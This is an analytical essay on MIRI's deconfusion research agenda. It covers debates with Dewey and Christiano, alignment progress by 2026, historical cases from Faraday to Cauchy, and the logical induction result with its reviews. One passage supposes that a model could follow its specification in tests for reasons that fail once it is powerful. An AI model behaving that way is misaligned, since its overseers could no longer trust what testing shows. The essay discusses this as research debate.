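Later writers worked on the distinction in public. *Selection vs Control* treats both concepts as meaningful but very different types of thing. A selection process searches a set of possibilities for those that score well. A control process, such as a thermostat, keeps pushing its surroundings towards some state and need not compare alternatives. *The ground of optimization* examines what connects the two. It tries to say what an engineer who improves a nail factory shares with a program that finds the value of *x* that minimizes a function,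 since both seem to be optimizing. These essays support Soares's claim that people had been using the word without a clear idea of what it covered.

### Daniel Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, set out his scepticism more than a year before the announcement. His organisation had already funded MIRI while expressing strong reservations about its research. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, discussed the part of Agent Foundations that tried to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this work, but had ended up with a simple one: if developers do not know what they are doing, they will make many mistakes, and in a very powerful system even a minor mistake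 could be catastrophic.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should worry if they had no description of an advanced AI that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's work would provide such a description. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone explain or fix a problem in a real one. The obvious candidate was AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal agent, but he could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers had found it a useful source of inspiration. He also noted that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of MIRI's work.

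He gave about a 20% chance that the research, if it matured and people did little other alignment work, would significantly help developers build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches. These were rough judgements, and given MIRI's disagreement, he thought it would be a mistake to give its view only a 1% chance. Even at 10%, he wanted somebody to do the research.

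Soares replied in the comments with an example from programming. In the early 1970s the designers of the C language chose to mark the end of text with a zero character instead of storing the text's length at the start. The choice seemed small, but a program that misses the marker can run on into memory it should not touch, and decades later this was still a major source of security holes. Soares feared that AGI designers would make similar choices early on. He did not think that an AGI's code had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely keep the system from working, and that another likely result was misalignment so obvious that the developers would know not to use it.

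Dewey had argued that if developers lacked some basic understanding, at least some of the resulting problems would probably show up early, in systems too weak to do great harm, and researchers could then go back and work on the theory. Soares also expected visible failures, but he thought a careful team might see that its system was misaligned and still be unable to fix it in any reasonable time, because an answer to "how do we direct its thinking at the right problem?" is hard to improvise late in development. On this account, confusion delays the careful team, and the danger depends on how long everyone else is prepared to wait.

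Soares and Dewey also differed about the record of basic theory. Soares thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories had helped engineers decide which tools to use. Dewey also counted the work of Turing and others in favour of basic science, but he wanted signs that MIRI's version applied to current systems. He thought MIRI's theory might have little left to add if developers could teach an AI to reason in ways people approve of. That doubt also applies to deconfusion, but his doubts about complete axioms do not, because deconfusion is a looser goal.

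### Aligning the AI that people already know how to build

Dewey took this alternative largely from Paul Christiano, who thought that AGI might come from methods much like existing ones and that researchers should work out how to align such a system. People usually call this "prosaic" alignment. As Dewey describes the idea, developers train a system to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or win human approval. The system could then do something terrible only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It could also learn to recognize unfamiliar situations and check with its users before acting.

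Christiano rejected the claim that the aim has to be very precise. He argued that a system with only the vaguest understanding of people could guess that they would object to its killing them. He pictured a large crater of good-enough interpretations of human preferences, with the right one at the centre. A system that landed anywhere in the crater would ask its users what they want and would not manipulate them, and their corrections would bring it closer to the centre. In terms of the rocket parable, the fins can correct the rocket's course, so it only has to be launched in roughly the right direction.

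If he was right, most of MIRI's argument loses its force. But the crater is about how well a system understands people, while the evolution example is about what a system pursues. A person can know exactly what evolution selected for and still use birth control. Christiano allowed for something like this when he wrote that a bad outcome would more likely come from getting the underlying framework wrong. The disagreement therefore depends on whether ordinary training puts a system inside the crater, which neither side could answer in 2017.

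One commenter on Dewey's post thought Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's partly because far fewer people had criticised it. Another objection was that if a careful overseer forbids an AI to use powerful techniques that nobody understands, a rival with a less careful overseer may overtake it. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, down to pseudocode, and that MIRI would run into many of the same problems. MIRI's idealised reasoners, for example, had reliability problems much like those of machine learning. His opponent took this as a reason to look for a better ideal, while Christiano thought researchers should concentrate on the difficulties that both approaches shared.

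The two camps were closer in 2018 than their methods suggest. In a footnote, Soares allowed that the easiest path to both alignable and unalignable AGI might use descendants of gradient descent. In that case, MIRI's clearer concepts would be useful for aligning a neural network. The camps disagreed more deeply about what good reasoning is like. Rice and Manheim quote a summary in which Jessica Taylor attributed to Christiano the intuition that the details of reasoning well may be "messy". If they are, there may be no simple core of good reasoning for deconfusion to find.

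### Solving problems before settling the concepts

Thomas Kwa, who spent a year on a research team that Soares mentored, came to doubt that the field needed to get its concepts straight first. He explained why in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue with two other LessWrong users. People often call alignment "preparadigmatic", borrowing from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who called the shared framework of a mature science its paradigm. Kwa read Kuhn as saying that paradigms are "kind of fake", in that they are approaches that caught on because they solved many people's problems, including those of people who had started with different approaches. So he advised researchers to solve whatever problems seem important to them, then try to solve other people's, and not worry much about whether the field has a paradigm.

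This has an advantage over judging confusion by introspection, because other people can tell when you have solved their problems. It also fits Kwa's experience of doing deconfusion. He described it as alternating between finding two conflicting intuitions and using philosophy, mathematics and computer science to resolve the conflict. He felt competent at resolving conflicts but never learned how to find a good one. In one exercise, a driver passes a cliff without swerving off it. The driver feels that they could have swerved, but in a deterministic universe they could not have. Kwa thought the puzzle was only about the meaning of "could" and found nothing exciting to resolve.

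Jeremy Gillen, who worked on the same team, replied that turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was a large part of the skill they were trying to learn. He had wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, because the agent could replace one part with something more detailed and leave the goal alone. A colleague, Peter Barnett, noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. To fix that, the agent had to model its own future planning, which led the team to questions MIRI had been studying for years. Gillen said the work produced no insights that were new to other people, but he understood the older research much better afterwards.

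His example supports the claim that some confusions are discovered only after others, since nobody on the team set out to study self-reference. It also looks a lot like Kwa's advice, because Gillen chose a problem, built something, saw it fail and repaired it, and the concepts improved along the way. The practical difference is how long to continue when no solvable problem appears. Vivek Hebbar, another member of the team, was happy to work on a problem that nobody had formally defined if he had a sense of its spirit. But he admitted that one person can have this sense and be unable to pass it on, which leaves colleagues little to check.

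Kwa also pointed to biology. Von Neumann worked out by theory alone that living things must copy hereditary information in digital form, but scientists needed X-ray data from crystals to find the structure of DNA. Kwa suspected that research on the insides of neural networks might also need more data before it needed better concepts. He later added a note that a reader had supplied important context for the example, so it should not carry too much weight. The example still shows that it matters what researchers can observe, and MIRI's argument was about systems that did not yet exist.

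### How the claim stands in 2026

Researchers now have far more capable systems to observe, and direct work on aligning them has had some success. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they comply with a specification, a document in which the developer sets out how the model should behave. Developers achieved this without an agreed definition of "optimization" or "aiming". The overview also warns that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes, and its graphs depict the author's intuitions. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) reports that its author has come to think the problem easier over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. But the author guesses that only 10%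 to 20% of the work is done and does not expect it to be finished in time.

These gains count against a strong version of MIRI's argument, that nobody could usefully work on aligning real systems until the concepts were clear. They do not refute Soares's actual claim, which was about systems so powerful that a small error in their goals would be disastrous. A model can follow its specification in tests for reasons that would no longer hold once it became that powerful, just as people's appetites served reproduction until people became clever enough to satisfy them without reproducing. But this defence could be used to dismiss almost any success with current systems, and Soares did not say in the 2018 post how much success should change MIRI's mind.

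The side effects of these successes are also disputed. *What just happened?*, an essay from August 2026, says that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that work done in the name of safety helped the three leading companies push towards AGI. If so, the work that made models better behaved also left less time to understand more powerful ones. That would make direct work less worthwhile than the measurements suggest, but it would not show that MIRI's concepts were what the field lacked.

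The remaining failures are no easier to interpret. The March overview lists adversarial robustness among the unsolved problems. This means keeping a system to its intended behaviour when somebody deliberately crafts inputs to break it. A developer can fail at this because the engineering is hard, or because competitors leave too little time, without being confused about anything. For image classifiers, researchers have long been able to state a version of the problem mathematically, as the requirement that no sufficiently small change to the picture should change the answer. The problem has stayed hard despite that precise statement. Meanwhile, compliance with specifications has improved, even though nobody can say precisely what it would mean for a model to have the right goals.

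## The examples from the history of science

Nate Soares also supported MIRI's argument with two examples from older sciences in the main text. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects by following intuitions he could not put into mathematics, and James Clerk Maxwell later found the equations. Archimedes solved problems that now belong to calculus about nineteen centuries before anyone had a general method for them. A footnote adds four more: the restatement of Newton's mechanics by Lagrange and Hamilton, Cauchy's overhaul of the theory behind calculus, the slow acceptance of complex numbers, and the search for formal foundations of mathematics.

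Soares drew three conclusions from this history. People can have mostly correct intuitions long before they can state them formally. A small community often works out the formal statement. Outsiders lose little by waiting for the short version, as most practical scientists could skip Faraday's journal and read Maxwell.

### Faraday's intuitions

In 1831 Faraday wound two coils of wire around an iron ring, ran a current through one and connected the other to an instrument that detects current. The instrument's needle moved only when he switched the current on or off. He explained this with "lines of force", curves like those that iron filings form around a magnet. A current appears in a loop of wire when the loop cuts across these lines, and the effect depends on how fast it cuts them. *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’* (Longair 2015), a commentary on Maxwell's work, says Faraday had the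 law in this qualitative form in 1831. Franz Neumann expressed it mathematically in 1845.

In 1846 Faraday speculated that light might be a disturbance travelling along the lines of force, and met considerable scepticism. In 1865 Maxwell argued that light is an electromagnetic wave, and described Faraday's proposal as the same in substance as his own. This strongly supports the claim that intuition can precede formal theory. Maxwell suspected that Faraday's lack of mathematics had helped. In a passage quoted in Science 2.0's *Maxwell and Faraday*, he wrote that it kept Faraday from pursuing the pure mathematics his discoveries would have suggested.

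Faraday had lacked data as well as better concepts. Maxwell noted that in 1846 nobody had the data to calculate how fast such waves would travel. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch supplied it in the 1850s by comparing two systems for measuring electric charge. The ratio between them implied a speed of 310,740,000 metres per second, and Léon Foucault had measured the speed of light at 298,000,000. The difference of about 4% was small enough to turn a speculation into a serious theory. Thomas Kwa's example, DNA, also had to wait for measurements.

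Maxwell also had the equations before he or anyone else clearly understood what they described. In 1861 and 1862 he imagined space as full of spinning vortices, with tiny "idle wheels" between them to stop them rubbing. The model led him to a new term in the equations and to the speed of the waves. By 1865 he had dropped the wheels, but he still believed in the aether, a material medium filling all of space, which physicists later abandoned. Longair quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought that the theory becomes simple only once you stop thinking in mechanical models, and that it took the generation of Hertz, Lorentz and Einstein to clarify its concepts. Soares treats a new formal theory as a sign that its authors have become less confused, but Maxwell's formal theory came decades before its concepts were clear.

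### From twenty equations to four

Soares wrote that Maxwell expressed Faraday's hundreds of pages "in three lines". In fact Maxwell listed twenty equations in his 1865 paper, *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field*, for twenty unknown quantities. Eighteen of them come in sets of three, one for each direction in space. The set for magnetic force is:

μα = dH/dy − dG/dz

μβ = dF/dz − dH/dx

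μγ = dG/dx − dF/dy

Here α, β and γ give the strength of the magnetic force in the three directions, μ depends on the material, and F, G and H are the components of a quantity Maxwell called electromagnetic momentum. Each line follows the same pattern with the letters moved round. Modern vector notation has a symbol for this pattern, so a physicist can write all three lines as **B** = ∇ × **A**.

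Physics Today's *Oliver Heaviside* (2015) credits Heaviside, an English telegraph engineer, with recasting Maxwell's twenty equations as the four students now learn. Longair thinks Maxwell's version needed only simple changes, but they mattered a great deal to readers. Hunt (2012) judges in *Oliver Heaviside* that Heaviside did more than anyone else to shape how people understood and used the theory in the fifty years after Maxwell's death. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Long Road to Maxwell's Equations* (2014), widespread adoption might have taken decades longer without the small group of "Maxwellians" who gave the equations their present form.

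All this supports Soares's view that distillation, the work of turning scattered ideas into a short statement that others can learn, is very valuable, and his miscount hardly matters. It matters more that Heaviside, who did the distilling, was self-educated and spent most of his life on the far fringes of science. He came across Maxwell's *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* in 1873, saw that it was important, and set out to learn the mathematics he needed to read it. Heaviside is a good example of Soares's observation that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, but he still had access to other scientists' publications. A private research group choosing members in 1873 would probably not have chosen him.

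### What Maxwell had read

Soares compared MIRI's unfinished work to Faraday's journal, which Faraday didn't need to promote because he could wait for somebody to distil it. Faraday did keep a laboratory diary, which the Spectator's *Faraday's Diary* (1928) put at about a million words and described as still unpublished. The first printed edition, *Faraday's diary* (1932), came out in eight volumes between 1932 and 1936, more than fifty years after Maxwell died.

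Maxwell worked from Faraday's *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, a long series of papers that began in the 1830s. In a preface quoted in Skulls in the Stars' *Maxwell on Faraday* (2009), he recalled that he had resolved to read no mathematics on the subject until he had read the *Researches* through. He knew that Faraday was said to think about electricity differently from the mathematicians. Maxwell's 1865 paper cites the *Researches* and expresses mathematically one of Faraday's vaguer notions, the "electrotonic state".

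The Faraday example supports deconfusion as a method but counts against withholding its early results. Maxwell gained a great deal from Faraday's lines of force, though Soares may be right that most physicists of the time would have gained little. Faraday could not have picked Maxwell out in advance and shared the work with him privately, because Maxwell was a baby when Faraday discovered induction.

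Maxwell also published his ideas before he had distilled them. He published in 1856, when he had only an analogy between magnetism and flowing water, and again in 1861 and 1862, using a model of vortices and idle wheels that he admitted was awkward. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré later wrote that French readers felt discomfort and even mistrust when they first read Maxwell's work. MIRI, by contrast, decided not to spend time sharing "half-confused thoughts" like these with a wider audience.

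Faraday did value some privacy. The IET, a British engineering institution, describes an unpublished notebook where he explored possibilities and questions, foreshadowing many of his discoveries. A researcher can keep such a notebook and still publish regularly. MIRI also wanted secrecy because it feared its insights might help people build dangerous AI sooner, and Faraday's career is not evidence for or against that concern.

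### Archimedes and the lost letter

Archimedes is a stranger example than Soares suggests. One of his results concerns the region between a parabola and a straight line that cuts across it. He fitted a triangle into the region, then a smaller triangle into each of the two gaps that remained, then four more into the new gaps, and so on. Each set of triangles has a quarter of the total area of the set before. If the first triangle has an area of 1, the whole region has an area of

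1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 4/3

Archimedes proved that the area could be neither more nor less than 4/3, rather than just trusting that an endless sum comes to that value. In another work he found tangents to a spiral, a problem that now belongs to differential calculus.

In the *Method*, a letter to Eratosthenes, the librarian at Alexandria, Archimedes explained how he found such results. He imagined cutting a figure into thin slices and balancing them on a lever against slices of a figure whose area he already knew. He did not regard this as a proof, and he supplied proofs separately. For each figure he knew what he had proved and what he had only found by weighing, so he was not confused about these problems. But he had no general procedure that would let an ordinary student solve the next one.

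The letter then disappeared. A scribe in Constantinople copied it in the tenth century, and in the thirteenth somebody scraped the parchment and reused it for a prayer book. The Danish scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg recognised the text underneath in 1906, more than two hundred years after the development of calculus. The Europeans who developed calculus had some of Archimedes' finished proofs, but the proofs did not show how he had thought of them. John Wallis, one of those mathematicians, suspected Archimedes of hiding his method on purpose, but Archimedes had written to Eratosthenes that he expected others to use the method to find theorems he had missed.

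The loss was an accident, so it isn't evidence about anyone's policy. But it counts against the idea that outsiders can safely wait for the polished version, because later mathematicians had that version and were still missing the rough one.

### Calculus before Cauchy

The footnote's mention of Augustin-Louis Cauchy raises a bigger difficulty. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus in the late seventeenth century, and Cauchy published the textbook that made it more rigorous in 1821. In between, mathematicians used calculus constantly without being able to explain why it worked.

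Suppose you want to know how fast x² grows as x increases. Newton's approach was to increase x by a tiny amount, *o*, and see how much x² changes:

(x + *o*)² − x² = 2x*o* + *o*²

Dividing by *o* gives 2x + *o*. He then dropped the leftover *o* because it was so small, and got 2x, which is correct. The philosopher George Berkeley objected in 1734 that this was cheating, because you cannot divide by *o* if it is zero, and you cannot drop it if it isn't. Cauchy answered by making limits the basis of the subject. You show that 2x + *o* gets as close to 2x as you like when *o* is small enough, without ever setting *o* to zero. When x is 3, for example, an *o* of 0.1 gives 6.1 and an *o* of 0.001 gives 6.001.

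Berkeley was right, and by Soares's definition the mathematicians of his day were confused. Some of them argued over whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0, 1 or a half. Yet in 1758 Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues used the same calculus to work out how Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, and predicted its closest approach to the Sun to within about a month. Lagrange published his mechanics in 1788, also before Cauchy repaired calculus. According to Longair, that book inspired Maxwell's treatment of electric currents in 1865. So Maxwell's work, one of the footnote's examples of clear thinking, rests on calculus from before Cauchy, another of its examples, had repaired it.

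Complex numbers, which involve square roots of negative numbers, have a similar history. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli took the equation x³ = 15x + 4, for which the standard formula gives an answer containing √−121. He calculated with this apparently impossible number as if it were ordinary, the impossible parts cancelled, and he got x = 4, which is correct because 4³ = 64 = 15 × 4 + 4. Mathematicians found a satisfying way to picture such numbers, as points on a plane, more than two centuries later.

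The work on the foundations of mathematics supports MIRI's argument much better. Alan Turing was trying to settle a question about foundations when he worked out in 1936 exactly what a machine can compute. His theory helped the engineers who built general-purpose electronic computers about a decade later. But the footnote's other examples show that people can do a great deal of useful and reliable engineering with concepts they cannot defend.

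### When a mistake can be corrected

MIRI can reasonably reply that mathematicians could use calculus before they understood it because observations exposed their errors. If Clairaut's prediction had been badly wrong, the comet would have appeared at a different time, and he could have looked for his mistake. People could also recover from larger failures. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858, when engineers still disagreed about how electricity behaves in a very long wire. Investors lost a lot of money, but the theory improved, and a new cable was working by 1866. The kind of AI failure that MIRI fears would leave nobody alive to try again.

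This answers the objection only if a first mistake with AGI would be final, and the historical examples do nothing to support that premise. The people in Soares's examples had no deadline, and their work took a long time. More than fifty years passed between Faraday's iron ring and Heaviside's four equations, with physicists in several countries publishing throughout. Cauchy gave calculus more rigorous foundations about a century and a half after its invention. Anyone who accepts both MIRI's shorter timelines and the historical comparison should be rather pessimistic about finishing in time.

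### The attempts that failed

Soares wrote that the history of science is "full of instances" in which correct intuitions later became precise theories. He is right, and his examples show that this happens. But a donor cannot use them to estimate how often it happens, because Soares chose them from among the successes. A historian could tell the same ten success stories whether there had been twenty attempts or two thousand.

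Failures are easy to find, and some involve the same people. In his 1865 paper Maxwell tried to explain gravity as he had just explained electricity and magnetism, by the action of a surrounding medium. But gravity pulls like things together, while like charges repel, and this difference reversed a sign in his calculation. He found that undisturbed space would have to contain an enormous store of energy, which large bodies somehow reduced. He wrote that he could not understand how a medium could have such properties, and gave up. Two years later his friend William Thomson, who had been one of the first to put electricity and magnetism into mathematical form, proposed that atoms were rings of swirling aether. Able physicists took the idea seriously for about two decades, and it led to some lovely mathematics about knots, but it was wrong about atoms.

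These failures also weaken Soares's conclusion about small communities. A handful of people worked out electromagnetism, but they depended on a large open literature. Faraday began his systematic study because a journal editor had asked him to survey the many articles on the subject, and Maxwell needed the German measurements. A small group also worked on the failed theory of vortex atoms. Small groups may produce most conceptual breakthroughs simply because they make most of the attempts.

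Faraday's intuitions are also much easier to call "mostly-correct" now than they were at the time. In 1850, Weber, in Germany, had a rival theory with exact mathematics, in which electric charges act on each other directly across a distance, with no lines of force in between. Faraday, in London, had suggestive pictures but no comparable mathematics.

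## Logical induction as evidence that the method works

The historical examples are other people's successes, so to show that MIRI could do this kind of research itself, Nate Soares listed results it had contributed to. Some are broad claims, such as that accidents with advanced AI are an important risk and that an aligned AI is at least possible in theory. Others are statements of problems, including corrigibility (how to build an AI that lets people correct it) and the Löbian obstacle (the difficulty Löb's theorem creates for a system that tries to trust its own proofs). The list also includes timeless decision theory and its successors, a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, work on cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and several smaller results from Agent Foundations.

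Soares discussed logical induction more than any other item on the list. It is also one of the easier items for an outsider to judge, because it consists of a definition, an algorithm and many published proofs.

### Why probability theory fails for mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals only with logical uncertainty, the kind you could resolve by thinking if you had enough time. Suppose you don't know whether a computer will print "even" or "odd". If it is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you are logically uncertain, because you could calculate the answer without looking at anything. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, no amount of thinking will help.

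Probability theory deals well with the coin but has no place for uncertainty about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B)

Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, A implies it, because B is then a fact of arithmetic. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the reasoner must be just as sure that it is false, for the same reason. A sensible probability for B, such as 10%, breaks the law in both cases.

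The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the law until somebody has proved that A implies B, but that leaves open what the probability should be in the meantime. A simple program can give every statement a probability of zero and change it to one when a proof turns up. The program will eventually be right about every theorem, but it is no help with a conjecture.

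### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner considers the statement 75% likely and will buy or sell shares at that price. The prices can change every day.

Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day *n*, it might have published everything that the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters. The reasoner has to set good prices well before the proofs arrive.

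Each trader is a computer program that takes the day's number and produces a strategy for that day. The strategy uses the prices up to and including that day's to decide what to buy and sell. The definition allows only efficient traders, whose daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number, such as *n*² or *n*³. Without this limit, a trader with unlimited time could work out every answer and beat any reasoner with less time.

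To value a trader's holdings, you consider every way of labelling statements true or false that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. Each labelling gives the trader a possible net worth. The trader *exploits* the market if these net worths, taken across all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is called a *logical inductor*.

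Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. Until then, the published theorems don't rule out that the shares are worthless.

| Day | Shares bought | Money spent | Lowest possible value of shares | Worst possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 | $10 | +$5 |
| 100 | 100 | $50 | $100 | +$50 |
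| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | +$500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its profit grows without limit. A market with this price therefore fails the criterion. To pass, it has to raise the price towards $1.

The criterion also covers statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose shares in such a statement cost 20 cents and shares in its negation cost 30. A trader can buy ten of each for $5. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the holdings are worth $10 either way. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

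*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, describes the forbidden trader as one with "finite risk tolerance" and unbounded profits. The idea comes from an older defence of probability theory, which holds that a rational person's beliefs must not let a bookmaker sell them a set of bets that is bound to lose. That standard is too strict for anyone with limited time, because a bookmaker can take their money by knowing one more theorem than they do. The new criterion protects the reasoner only against efficient strategies.

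### How to build such a market

It is not obvious that any market could satisfy the criterion, because prices depend on what traders do and traders respond to prices. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents the statement is true and traders should buy, but at 60 cents it is false and they should sell.

"Logical Induction" deals with this by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the statements at once.

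The algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each one a budget that limits its losses, and combines them into a single "supertrader" that includes more of them each day. It then sets prices that the supertrader cannot exploit. The supertrader is built so that it can exploit any market that an efficient trader could, so no efficient trader can exploit these prices either.

### Remote digits of π

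The Ackermann function, Ack(*n*, *n*), grows so quickly that its values soon become too large to write out. Each *n* gives a short statement, "digit number Ack(*n*, *n*) of π is a 7", but checking one of these statements could take longer than any computer will last.

The example assumes that a tenth of these statements are true and that no efficient strategy can pick out which. If the market kept pricing them at 20 cents, a trader could sell, receiving 20 cents a share and paying out an average of 10. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could buy and gain an average of 5 cents a share. By staking only a small part of its money each time and waiting for the answers, it could limit its possible losses while its winnings grew. Neither plan works at 10 cents, and "Logical Induction" proves that the price for the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 10 cents as *n* increases. Once somebody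 computes a particular digit, the price of the statement about it moves to zero or $1.

The algorithm has no built-in information that π has ten possible digits or that they turn up about equally often. The result depends on the assumption that the digits are hard to predict, which is plausible, but "Logical Induction" does not prove it.

### What the authors proved

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that every price converges. If the price of a statement kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents on every swing. They also proved that the limiting prices obey the ordinary laws of probability.

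Their result on timely learning is more useful. Write φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … for a list of theorems that a program can produce quickly, even if the proofs are enormous, and P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) for the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n*. Then

P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) → 1

A very slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2 even though nobody can prove this in general. "It prints 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*" is easy to write down for any *n*, but confirming it may require running the program for millions of days. The market still comes to price the *n*th statement near $1 by day *n*. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the confirmation and make a profit of at least 10 cents. "Logical Induction" compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

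Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust. If a statement is priced on the assumption that its price will later exceed 95 cents, that conditional price is roughly 95 cents or more, even if the statement's ordinary price today is low. Logicians showed in the 1930s that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for systems that rely on formal proof, and MIRI had been struggling with the same obstacle in its work on agents that build successors. Probabilities make this obstacle less restrictive. For example, when a statement is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will land on.

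The paper lists 17 features that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, many of them decades old. The researchers designed their algorithm to have two of these, that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and found that ten others followed. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important, although the researchers chose which features to list and acknowledged that people could disagree about how well the algorithm achieves some of them.

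### What they did not prove

Garrabrant and his co-authors described the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and the proofs give only weak guarantees about how quickly the prices improve. "Timely" means that the *n*th price is good by day *n* once *n* is large enough, which could take a very long time.

A weakness of the logical induction criterion is that it guarantees nothing about the price on any particular day, and someone with a real decision to make would want that guarantee. "Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if you set every price to zero on day 23. The same is true if you set every price to zero for the first billion days.

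The algorithm also lacks at least three of the 17 features. It does not run efficiently, and it cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. It also does not become certain of a general rule after seeing every example confirmed. If every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but the axioms cannot prove it, the price of the general statement stays below $1 forever. No computable method can have this last feature and also settle on logically consistent beliefs.

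"Logical Induction" leaves open whether logical inductors have two more features, including the ability to answer questions about impossible situations, such as what would follow if a deterministic program gave a different output from the one it actually gives. This is close to the difficulty with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, so logical induction left a central problem open even within Agent Foundations. It also does not directly address alignment, since a logical inductor has no goals and none of the theorems concerns how to give an AI system the right ones.

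### From no theory to one

Soares was less bothered by these limits than an engineer would be, because he cared mainly that MIRI now had a theory of "sane-seeming" probabilities for mathematical facts, where before it had none. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and he said it was not meant for that. He said MIRI was "not fully out of the dark", but he thought logical induction gave at least a clue about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics, which might matter for AI systems that do the same.

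It is reasonable to value a definition, because people can prove things about it, find where it fails and try to improve it. The theorem about ruined days, for example, shows exactly what is wrong with the criterion.

But Soares made the step sound larger than it was. "Logical Induction," the 2016 paper, describes several earlier theories. Abram Demski had published a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities also became consistent in the limit, and Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set of probabilities in 2013, although no computer can approximate them. The paper presents its main advance as getting reasonable probabilities early, before the proofs arrive. MIRI had gone from a handful of unsatisfactory theories to a much better one. Whether that counts as going from nothing to something depends on what "sane-seeming" means, which was Soares's own judgment.

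### Outside reviews

The best check on MIRI's own opinion is a review that Open Philanthropy conducted in 2016 before deciding on a grant. It covered five recent results that MIRI had chosen as some of its best. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, divided the internal reviews of the written papers among themselves, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

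Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on formal proof systems, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered.

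People should be careful about quoting this verdict against logical induction, because no outside academic reviewed that result. It was one of the five, but MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey saw a presentation and wrote assessments. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, and Open Philanthropy wanted to see the finished paper before deciding.

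MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to talk to its researchers. That prediction doesn't help MIRI's case much, because MIRI expected the same reaction whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares (2016) still called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded. A MIRI representative pointed out in an online exchange, *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, that Open Philanthropy had excluded the only work MIRI had tailored for publication.

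A year later Open Philanthropy made a larger grant. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher had given logical induction a "very positive review". It did not name the reviewer, but said the field generally regarded this person as outstanding and that it had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. MIRI reported in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that Open Philanthropy had "updated favorably" about MIRI's technical output.

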